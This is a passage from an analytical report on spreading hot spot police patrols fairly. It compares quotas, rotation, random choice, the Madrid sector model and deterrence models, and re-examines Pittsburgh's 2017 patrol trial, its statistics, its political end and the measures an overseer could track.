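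A quota equalises only the number of slots per district. Two districts with three slots each may differ greatly in crime, population and area, and the spread of patrols depends on where the district boundaries are. The same cells can also fill a district's slots every week, so a quota guarantees some spread between districts but none within them.

### Rotation and random choice

Police can vary the list by rotating patrols among places. How much less crime the list then captures depends on which slots rotate. In the invented city of 100 cells, with three patrol slots, cells 1 to 6 had 12, 10, 6, 8, 4 and 3 per cent of the crime. Always choosing cells 1 to 3 captured 28 per cent. Rotating all three slots evenly through the six cells would capture 21.5 per cent. If cells 1 and 2 kept their slots and only the third rotated evenly through cells 3 to 6, the list would capture 27.25 per cent. Patrols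 would still visit all six cells over time, and the effective number of cells would be 4.8, compared with 3 for the static list and 6 for the full rotation.

Rotating only the last few slots is therefore usually better than moving the whole force from district to district, which would have far greater drawbacks. Elzayn and colleagues consider a similar scheme, in which every officer is sent to each district in turn to learn where crime occurs. They call it "unreasonable" because some districts have far too many officers while others have too few.

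Pittsburgh police alternated between the two halves of each police zone, which shows that a force can run a rotation in practice. A fixed schedule is easy to explain and guarantees every place a turn, but offenders may learn it. Drawing lots prevents that, but a place may by chance go many weeks without a turn. If ten cells share four slots each week, each cell has a 40 per cent chance of a slot in any week and gets one in about 21 weeks a year on average. The chance that a given cell gets no slot for eight weeks in a row is about 2 per cent. If an analyst finds that too high, they can guarantee each cell a turn after a set number of weeks without one.

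Suppose those ten cells have predicted rates of 3.6, 3.5, 3.4 and so on down to 2.7 crimes a year. Choosing the top four every week would capture 13.8 crimes a year, and the lottery would capture 12.6. If patrols prevent a quarter of the crime wherever they go, the lottery would result in 0.3 more crimes a year, or about one every three years.

The police must decide in advance how close cells' predictions have to be to count as a near-tie. A wider pool spreads patrols further but includes quieter cells. The police could give cells with more predicted crime a better chance in the draw, which brings each cell's long-run share of patrols closer to its need. Random choice also lets the analyst test whether the patrols work.

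### Patrol sectors in Madrid

A hot spot list gives each place a full patrol slot or none, but officers on foot can divide their time more finely. Liberatore, Camacho-Collados and Quijano-Sánchez (2021), in *Equity in the Police Districting Problem*, designed patrol sectors for central Madrid, which has about 150,000 residents in 5.2 square kilometres. Their program groups 111 small census areas into two or six sectors and sets how long officers should spend in each area, allowing for the time it takes to walk between areas.

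The program calculates a service score for each area and a contact score for each population group, defined by region of birth, such as Spain, Africa or Asia. The service score is the area's patrol time divided by the time it would receive if patrols were allocated in proportion to thefts. The contact score is calculated the same way for each group, but with residents in place of thefts. The program is designed to raise the lowest score of each kind, and a weight sets the relative importance of the two kinds.

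For the night of Saturday 13 October 2012, with six sectors, the results were as follows.

| Priority | Lowest service score | Lowest contact score |
|---|---|---|
| Service first | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Compromise | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Contact first | 0.05 | 0.91 |

Maximising the contact score leaves at least one area with almost none of the patrol it needs. Accepting a score about 0.01 lower mostly solves this. Liberatore and colleagues found a similar pattern on the Sunday morning and Monday afternoon they also tested, although their software ran out of time before it could prove that any of its solutions was the best.

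This trade-off is much gentler than in Indianapolis, probably for two reasons. The Madrid program can adjust patrol time by the minute, so it doesn't have to give an area either full patrol or none. Madrid's population groups also live closer together than those in some other cities, where Liberatore and colleagues expect less favourable results. In an extreme case, two groups of equal size live in separate areas, one with three-quarters of the thefts and the other with a quarter. Dividing patrol by thefts then gives the first group three times as much as the second, and any step towards equality takes time from the area with more thefts. There is no conflict if both groups live in both areas in equal numbers.

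A 2023 follow-up by Liberatore, Camacho-Collados and Quijano-Sánchez, *Towards social fairness in smart policing*, supports this explanation. It simulated 30 cities with 100 areas each and scored the conflict between service and contact from 0 to 1. The average score was only 0.08, and scores were higher where minority residents lived in areas with more crime. The paper's conclusion describes the trade-off as both low and strong, but an average of 0.08 fits "low" better, at least for these artificial cities. The paper also found that equalising officers' exposure to crime across sectors left residents almost no worse off.

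In the 2021 study, the new sectors scored better than the police's existing ones in every comparison. These comparisons favoured the new sectors, because the program designed each set using the thefts that happened during that very shift, which no police force knows in advance. The existing sectors also had to serve every shift. A better test would design the sectors using thefts from earlier weeks.

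The contact score also has a weakness, because the thefts clustered around nightlife on Saturday and a flea market on Sunday, where many of the people who met officers presumably lived elsewhere. Wheeler's cap uses records of the people police stopped, which are a better guide in such places. Madrid's method also suits a compact area better than a whole city. A ten-hour night provides 3,600 patrol minutes across six sectors, or about half an hour per area including walking, whereas officers in a large city would spend much of that time driving.

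### Allocating patrols by what they deter

All these methods measure the loss of accuracy by how much crime a patrol reaches or detects. Other models aim to minimise the crime that remains after offenders respond to the patrols. *Proactive Policing* uses a multinomial logit model, which gives each location a weight for its attractiveness to offenders and assumes that they choose locations in proportion to these weights. Police resources lower a location's weight, which may push crime elsewhere or also reduce it nearby.

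In a simplified version, 100 potential offenders choose between street A, street B and committing no crime, with weights of 6, 3 and 1. Without patrols, 60 offend in A and 30 in B. One unit of patrol halves a street's weight. If it goes to A, the weights become 3, 3 and 1, so 43 people offend in each street and total crime falls only from 90 to 86. If a second unit were assigned using the original counts, it would also go to A, leaving 82 crimes. Dividing that unit between the two streets, which are now equally attractive, would leave 81.

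Spreading patrols can therefore be efficient as well as fair, if offenders move easily. Two theoretical studies reach a similar conclusion. Schlicher and Lurkin (2022), in *Fighting Pickpocketing using a Choice-based Resource Allocation Model*, prove that the best budget for a location is proportional to its initial attractiveness and to thieves' sensitivity to protection. Bandyopadhyay, Cabrales and Das (2026), in *To catch a thief*, find that with a fixed police budget, society does best when policing is proportional to the value of criminal opportunities in each area. Otherwise, offenders would move to areas with too little policing for the opportunities there.

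These results depend on how freely offenders move and on their knowing roughly where the police are. Experiments have rarely found crime moving to nearby streets. If it mostly stays put, the efficiency case for spreading patrols is weaker. In *Hot Spot Policing*, Lazzati and Menichini use game theory to study displacement and propose alternative place-based policies whose benefits spread to other areas.

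The models have had little testing with patrols. The New York case study in *Proactive Policing* concerns surveillance cameras, which, unlike patrols, don't move or stop people. An analyst would also need to estimate how strongly patrols deter crime in each place. For now, the models are more useful for checking an allocation than for producing one. If the result changes completely when the analyst assumes slightly more displacement, the city shouldn't rely on it.

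### The methods compared

The losses in this table are approximate and can't be used to rank the methods, because they come from different cities and measures. The figures for quotas, rotation and random choice come from the invented examples.

| Method | What it equalises | Data on race or origin | Cost | Makes the list change over time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on minority stops | Limits the minority share of people stopped | Yes | New York: about 45% of captured crime for a share of 80% | No |
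| Penalty in the model | Patrol per resident of each group | Yes | Indianapolis: 23 to 71% of captured crime | No |
| Equal chance of detection | Offenders' chance of being caught in each district | No | Philadelphia: none with 400 officers and a four-point tolerance | No |
| District quota | Minimum number of slots per district | No | 2% of captured crime for one slot, 18% for an equal split | No |
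| Rotation | Turns among the places in the pool | No | 0.75 percentage points for one rotating slot, 6.5 for all three | Yes |
| Random choice among near-ties | Chances among similar places | No | 9% of the crime captured by those slots | Yes |
| Equitable patrol sectors | Patrol relative to crime and to each group's size | Yes | Madrid: lowest service score falls from 0.90 to 0.82 | Only if sectors are redrawn |
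| Deterrence-based allocation | Often policing relative to criminal opportunity | No | May capture less crime in order to prevent more | Only if offenders' choices change |

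## Testing a combined programme: the Pittsburgh trial and its end

Most of the evidence on spreading patrols comes from simulations and past records, but Pittsburgh's police tried a combined programme on the street for 12 months from November 2017. Fitzpatrick and colleagues found that serious violent crime in hot spots was about a quarter lower when officers patrolled them more. Within two years of the trial's end, the city had shelved the programme and passed a law that made it hard to restart.

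### Alternating halves of six police zones

Pittsburgh has six police zones. The researchers split each zone in two and selected three chronic and three temporary hot spots in each half every week. Officers carried out extra patrols at the hot spots in one half, and the hot spots in the other half served as the control group. The next week the halves swapped roles. At any time, the police had 36 hot spots to patrol, covering about half a per cent of the city, and the control group had another 36. Over 52 weeks this produced 1,872 cell-weeks (one cell observed for one week) with extra patrol and 1,872 without.

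Statisticians call this a crossover design, because the same places switch between the treatment and control groups. A chronic hot spot that stayed on Pittsburgh's list appeared in both groups, whereas in an ordinary trial with 72 fixed places, the worst corners might all land in one group by chance. Half of every zone also had patrols each week, so a heatwave or a payday affected both groups. The design helped less with temporary hot spots, because a flare-up could be over before its half of the zone changed groups. For temporary hot spots, the trial mostly compared two sets of flare-ups that the same model had picked.

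A crossover trial can mislead if patrols in one week affect crime in the next. If the benefit of patrol lasted into the following week, crime in the control weeks would be too low and the trial would understate the effect. If offenders put off robberies until the officers had gone, the trial would overstate it, because each postponed robbery lowers the treated count by one and raises the control count by one. Twelve postponed robberies would produce the trial's entire result even if patrol prevented no crime. This is unlikely, since nothing suggests that offenders knew the schedule, but comparing crime in adjacent cells can't rule it out.

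Officers were meant to patrol each hot spot for 45 minutes a day but averaged 35.5. They made over 24,000 patrols, an average of nearly two visits a day to each hot spot, lasting about 19 minutes each. Officers could see a live crime map on their patrol car laptops. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the lists supplemented the zone commanders' existing way of directing patrols.

### Twenty-four fewer crimes

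The table gives the number of serious violent crimes on each list. The last column gives a 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the counts assuming that crimes occur independently.

| List | Crimes without extra patrol | Crimes with extra patrol | Reduction | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic | 80 | 61 | 24% | 45% fewer to 6% more |
| Temporary | 15 | 10 | 33% | 70% fewer to 48% more |
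| Both | 95 | 71 | 25% | 45% fewer to 2% more |

The total difference of 24 crimes was 1.6 per cent of Pittsburgh's serious violent crime that year. Treating both halves of every zone every week might have doubled the difference.

The temporary hot spots had the larger percentage reduction, but it represents only five crimes. Two more crimes in the treated temporary hot spots would have cut their reduction to 20 per cent, below that of the chronic ones. Carnegie Mellon nevertheless lists the reduction for temporary hot spots, which it puts at 34 per cent, before the one for chronic hot spots. Route Fifty, a news site about state and local government, then reported 34 per cent as the drop in crime in hot spots generally.

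Fitzpatrick and colleagues also report a 39.7 per cent reduction in Black and other non-White victims of these crimes. If that is right, the residents whom critics expected the patrols to harm were the ones they helped most. But this estimate is even less certain than the overall result, because it is based on only some of the victims in a small trial.

### Why the published interval is too narrow

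Fitzpatrick and colleagues describe the overall reduction as statistically significant, but a calculation from their own standard deviations puts it on the borderline. Hot spots averaged 0.0379 crimes a week with extra patrol and 0.0507 without it, a difference of 0.0128. The standard deviations were 0.20 and 0.22. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance between repeated trials, is therefore

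SE = √(0.20² / 1,872 + 0.22² / 1,872) = 0.0069

The difference is 1.9 times its standard error. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.0006 to 0.0263, or from one extra crime over the year to 49 fewer. If the patrols had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 6 per cent of the time, just above the usual 5 per cent threshold.

The interval from the published regression implies a standard error of about 0.002, probably because the researchers used ordinary least squares on 361,719 cell-weeks from the whole city. In its standard form, this method assumes that crime varies by the same amount in every cell. Nearly all of those cell-weeks had no crime. For rare events, the variance is about equal to the average, so a citywide average of 0.004 crimes a week gives a standard deviation of √0.004, or about 0.063. The hot spot standard deviations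 of 0.20 and 0.22 are more than three times as large. Replacing them with 0.063 in the formula gives a standard error of 0.0021, which matches the regression.

The crossover design doesn't justify the smaller figure. Comparing a place with itself removes lasting differences between places, but those account for very little of the variation here. In a cell with a steady 0.05 crimes a week, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of √0.05, or 0.22, the same as that observed in the control group. The usual remedy is to calculate robust standard errors, which allow the variance to differ between cells. Another check is to randomly swap the treatment and control labels thousands of times and count how often the difference reaches 24.

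The patrols probably did prevent some crime. Braga and Weisburd found an average reduction of 16 per cent across 60 earlier tests, which is well inside the Pittsburgh interval. If we accept that evidence, the true effect in Pittsburgh is likely to be somewhat below 25 per cent. The trial provides almost no reliable evidence about temporary hot spots on their own.

### Neighbouring cells, foot patrols and arrests

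Fitzpatrick and colleagues found no evidence that crime moved to adjacent cells. They found a weakly significant reduction in crime there, which, if real, would mean the benefit spilled over.

Small changes in neighbouring cells matter because each hot spot has eight of them. Untreated neighbours averaged 0.014 violent crimes a week. Assuming no two hot spots shared a neighbour, the cells around treated hot spots would have had about 210 such crimes in the year if the patrols had no effect on them. A 10 per cent rise would cancel 21 of the 24 crimes prevented, and a 10 per cent fall would nearly double the benefit. Chance could shift the comparison of neighbouring cells by about 40 crimes either way. The trial therefore can't distinguish modest displacement from modest spillover, and the pooled variance presumably makes the spillover look more certain than it is.

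Only foot patrols, not car patrols, produced a statistically significant reduction. This is plausible, since people notice an officer on foot more than a passing car. But the crossover determined only which places got patrols, not whether officers walked or drove, and they may have walked more in busy shopping streets or in good weather. A significant result for one kind of patrol and a non-significant one for the other also doesn't show that their effects differ. A force could test this by randomly choosing each week which hot spots get foot patrols.

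Officers made four arrests during the patrols, or about one per 6,000 visits. This is good evidence that the forecasts did not send large numbers of people to jail, and it makes a feedback loop through arrests unlikely. It is weaker evidence that the patrols imposed no burden, because it excludes stops, searches and questioning that ended without an arrest, and stops were the main source of harm in New York's impact zones. Four arrests are also far too few to compare racial groups.

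Carnegie Mellon University says that the project cost the police nothing because officers used their discretionary time, but they could have used that time for other work. At 35.5 minutes a day each, the 36 treated hot spots took about 7,750 hours of patrol over the year, roughly the working time of four full-time officers if each patrolled alone. That is about 320 hours for each of the 24 crimes prevented.

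### The price of the temporary slots

Each list had 936 treated cell-weeks. Patrols appear to have prevented 19 crimes on the chronic list, or one per 200 hours of patrol, and five on the temporary list, or one per 775 hours. This difference does not necessarily mean that Pittsburgh would have prevented 14 more violent crimes a year by giving the temporary slots to chronic hot spots.

This overstates the loss, because patrolling the top chronic hot spots twice as much wouldn't double the benefit. A city that gave up its temporary slots would use them for the fourth, fifth and sixth chronic cells in each half-zone. Suppose those cells have half as much crime as the top three. They would have about 40 crimes in the same number of weeks, and patrols that prevent 24 per cent would prevent nine or ten. Keeping the temporary slots would then mean preventing four or five fewer crimes a year, rather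 than 14 fewer, which is close to the estimate of five or six from the researchers' capture curves.

The crime prevention lost by keeping a temporary slot also differs from slot to slot. Suppose the first, second and third temporary slots prevent 2.5, 1.5 and 1 crimes a year across the city, and the fourth, fifth and sixth chronic cells would prevent 4, 3 and 2.5. Swapping the third temporary slot for the fourth chronic cell prevents three more crimes a year. Swapping the second for the fifth prevents 1.5 more, and swapping the first for the sixth prevents no more, so a city could keep its first temporary slot with almost no loss in crime prevention.

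The zone quotas, on the other hand, gave every half-zone three chronic slots, however violent it was, so the fourth-ranked cell in a violent half-zone could have had more crime than the top-ranked cell in a quiet one. If the police had been free to reassign the temporary slots anywhere in the city, they might have prevented more than ten crimes.

Chance affects this result more than any of these adjustments. The difference of 14 has a standard error of about 13, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 39 crimes a year to a gain of 11. The capture curves used three years of records, so they are a better guide to the loss from spreading patrols more widely than one year of patrol results.

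### From pause to council approval

The programme first stopped because funding for the partnership between the city and Carnegie Mellon ran out at the end of 2019. The university stopped sharing data with the police that December. Action Network's *Confronting Racial Prejudice at Carnegie Mellon University*, a student petition, says the partnership had received $600,000 in grant money from the Richard King Mellon Foundation since 2016.

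The decision not to restart the programme was political. In January 2020, a University of Pittsburgh institute for technology law and policy announced an independent task force on the algorithms that local governments use (Pitt Cyber, 2020). On 25 May, a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, and protests followed across the country. In their petition, the Carnegie Mellon students argued that predictive algorithms amplify racist policing and demanded that the university cut ties with the Pittsburgh police.

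The task force urged the city to keep the programme suspended. In his reply, Mayor Bill Peduto shared its concern that such programmes could "exacerbate implicit bias and racial inequities". According to Route Fifty, he had no plans to restart the programme and suggested in a letter of 16 June that hot spots might benefit more from a social worker or an outreach team. His office did not respond when the site asked whether the city had made any progress on this.

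Carnegie Mellon replied to critics that the models predicted places, not individuals, used no racial data and had led to only four arrests. It added that the project had complied with the university's rules for research. It held a public listening session on 26 June, six months after the project had ended.

Councillor Corey O'Connor introduced a bill in August. He told Pittsburgh City Paper (2020) that the city wasn't using predictive policing at the time, but that the police should have to make their case to the council before starting again. The original draft, Pittsburgh City Council's *Ordinance amending and supplementing the Pittsburgh Code of Ordinances* (2020), allowed the council to approve a system only if it found that the system did not perpetuate bias, agreed with peer-reviewed research and posed "no risk" to civil rights, a condition that no patrol programme could meet if taken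 literally.

The draft also defined predictive policing broadly, as any program or software used to predict crime, including its "locations or frequency". That definition seems to cover even a spreadsheet that averages the past 12 months of crime to choose next week's patrols, so the police couldn't avoid the rule by dropping the neural network and keeping the chronic list.

Davidson (2020) reports in *Pittsburgh City Council told facial recognition bill should be stronger* that several computer scientists asked the council to go further and impose an outright ban, and that one cited biased data such as historical arrests. The Pittsburgh models used no arrest data, so that objection did not apply to them, although it does apply to other systems.

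The council passed an amended bill on 22 September with eight votes in favour and one abstention. According to the local newsroom PublicSource, the bill requires the council's approval before the city acquires or uses such technology. In an emergency, the public safety director can authorise it for up to 90 days without a vote. Davidson (2020) reports in *Mayor Peduto to sign legislation restricting facial recognition in Pittsburgh* that Councillor Ricky Burgess voted for the bill but called it "window dressing" for the Black community. He complained that it changed nothing the police were doing, which was true of predictive policing because the programme had already stopped.

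New Orleans and Oakland went further and passed outright bans, in December 2020 and January 2021 respectively, according to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. Pittsburgh's rule appears to be still in force in December 2026, and there is no public sign that the council has repealed it or approved a predictive system under it.

### What geographic spread did not settle

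Over the year, the temporary hot spots covered 9.0 per cent of the city, or about 650 cells, while the chronic ones covered 1.8 per cent, or about 130. The researchers had offered this wider coverage as an answer to concerns about equity, but it did little to satisfy the critics, who mostly had other concerns.

The mayor and the students objected to racial inequality, which can occur even with a wide footprint and a model that uses no racial data. Residents who see patrols as a burden may think a footprint five times as large is worse, because it brings the programme to more streets.

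The programme also drew objections because nobody had consulted residents. *Fairness in Algorithmic Policing* argues that the debate has focused so much on racial bias that it neglects the role of consent in deciding how to share the benefits and burdens of policing. The Pittsburgh Task Force on Public Algorithms found no external review of the programme and no effort to involve or inform the public before it began. Several task force members found the early results compelling and thought the system probably improved on the human judgment it supplemented, while others distrusted the data. All agreed that the secrecy justified suspending the programme.

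Details of the programme were unclear even to people who studied it. The task force's report quotes a description of the hot spots as areas of 500 square feet, but they were 500 feet on each side, or 250,000 square feet.

The task force contrasted the programme with a child welfare tool that Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, had used since 2016. The tool produces a risk score that helps staff decide which reports of neglect to investigate. The county held six meetings about it, including three open community meetings to which it invited more than 30 groups. It also paid for an outside ethical analysis, published its response and commissioned two independent evaluations. The tool has still drawn heavy criticism, so openness doesn't guarantee acceptance, but it did give critics documents to examine.

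Suspending the hot spot programme didn't give residents a say in patrols, however, because zone commanders still decided where to send officers without a public vote, as they always had. The task force recommends comparing any algorithm with the human process it would replace. By that standard, the council should have asked for the commanders' own choices of patrol locations and compared their accuracy, spread and racial distribution with those of the two lists.

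Residents at a task force meeting in March 2020 suggested using the forecasts to direct help with housing, poverty and unemployment instead of police. Spreading patrols more evenly would not address their objection to sending police. The chronic list suits their proposal better than the temporary one, because a housing programme needs time to work and most flare-ups would end before it could help. Streets on the chronic list have been violent for years.

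The trial raises a question of consent. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), a speaker named Joh cautioned against applying these technologies experimentally. Pittsburgh's researchers deliberately withheld half of the predicted hot spots from the police each week. They needed this control group to learn whether the patrols worked, and the police could not have patrolled every hot spot anyway. Telling residents about a trial in advance would answer Joh's concern better than running a programme without a trial.

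### What an overseer should measure

The draft ordinance listed what the police would have to disclose before approval, such as the purpose of a system, its data, who could use it and how they would protect civil rights. It did not require regular reports on results. A council that approved a combined programme would need those as well. These are the most useful measures:

| Measure | Compare with | Warning sign |
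|---|---|---|
| Serious violent crime in patrolled hot spots | Similar hot spots that chance left without patrol | No difference once there are enough data |
| Violent crime in adjacent cells | Neighbours of unpatrolled hot spots | A rise large enough to cancel the benefit |
| Minutes of patrol per hot spot, on foot and by car | The planned dose | Some zones regularly miss visits |
| Footprint and persistence of each list | The previous year | Temporary slots keep going to the same cells |
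| Crime at unpatrolled temporary hot spots | The same cells in other weeks | No rise when the model forecast one |
| Stops, searches, arrests and complaints per 100 patrol hours | Ordinary patrols, and each racial group | Many stops that find nothing |
| Patrol hours and victims by racial group | Each group's share of violent crime | A group with many victims gets little patrol |
| Emergency response times | Shifts without hot spot patrols | Longer waits for callers |
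| Residents' experience of the patrols | Residents near unpatrolled hot spots | Young men report unfair treatment |

The first measure is the hardest to obtain, because serious violence is rare even in hot spots. A trial of Pittsburgh's size with the same effect would have to run for a little over two years to have an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. Judging the chronic list separately would take about three years, and the temporary list nearly eight. A council that reviews the programme every year should therefore not cancel the temporary list, or declare it a success, on the basis of one year's results. It could also track a more common outcome, such as all assaults, provided it chooses that outcome before it sees the results.

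If police already draw lots among places with similar forecasts, the places not drawn each week can serve as the control group, so the programme no longer has to set aside half of its hot spots for one. The analyst only has to save each week's full list, including the places nobody patrolled, and record which places officers visited.

Stops are easier to measure than arrests, but only if officers record them. A programme with 7,750 patrol hours a year and one stop every ten hours would have 775 stops, enough to show a large racial gap that four arrests would be too few to show. The overseer should also count how many stops led to evidence of a crime.

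Someone other than the designers should do the analysis. In Pittsburgh, the researchers who built the models also evaluated them. An outside statistician with access to the weekly counts could have checked the standard errors within a day. The council could make its approval expire after a fixed period, so that the police must publish these figures before continuing.
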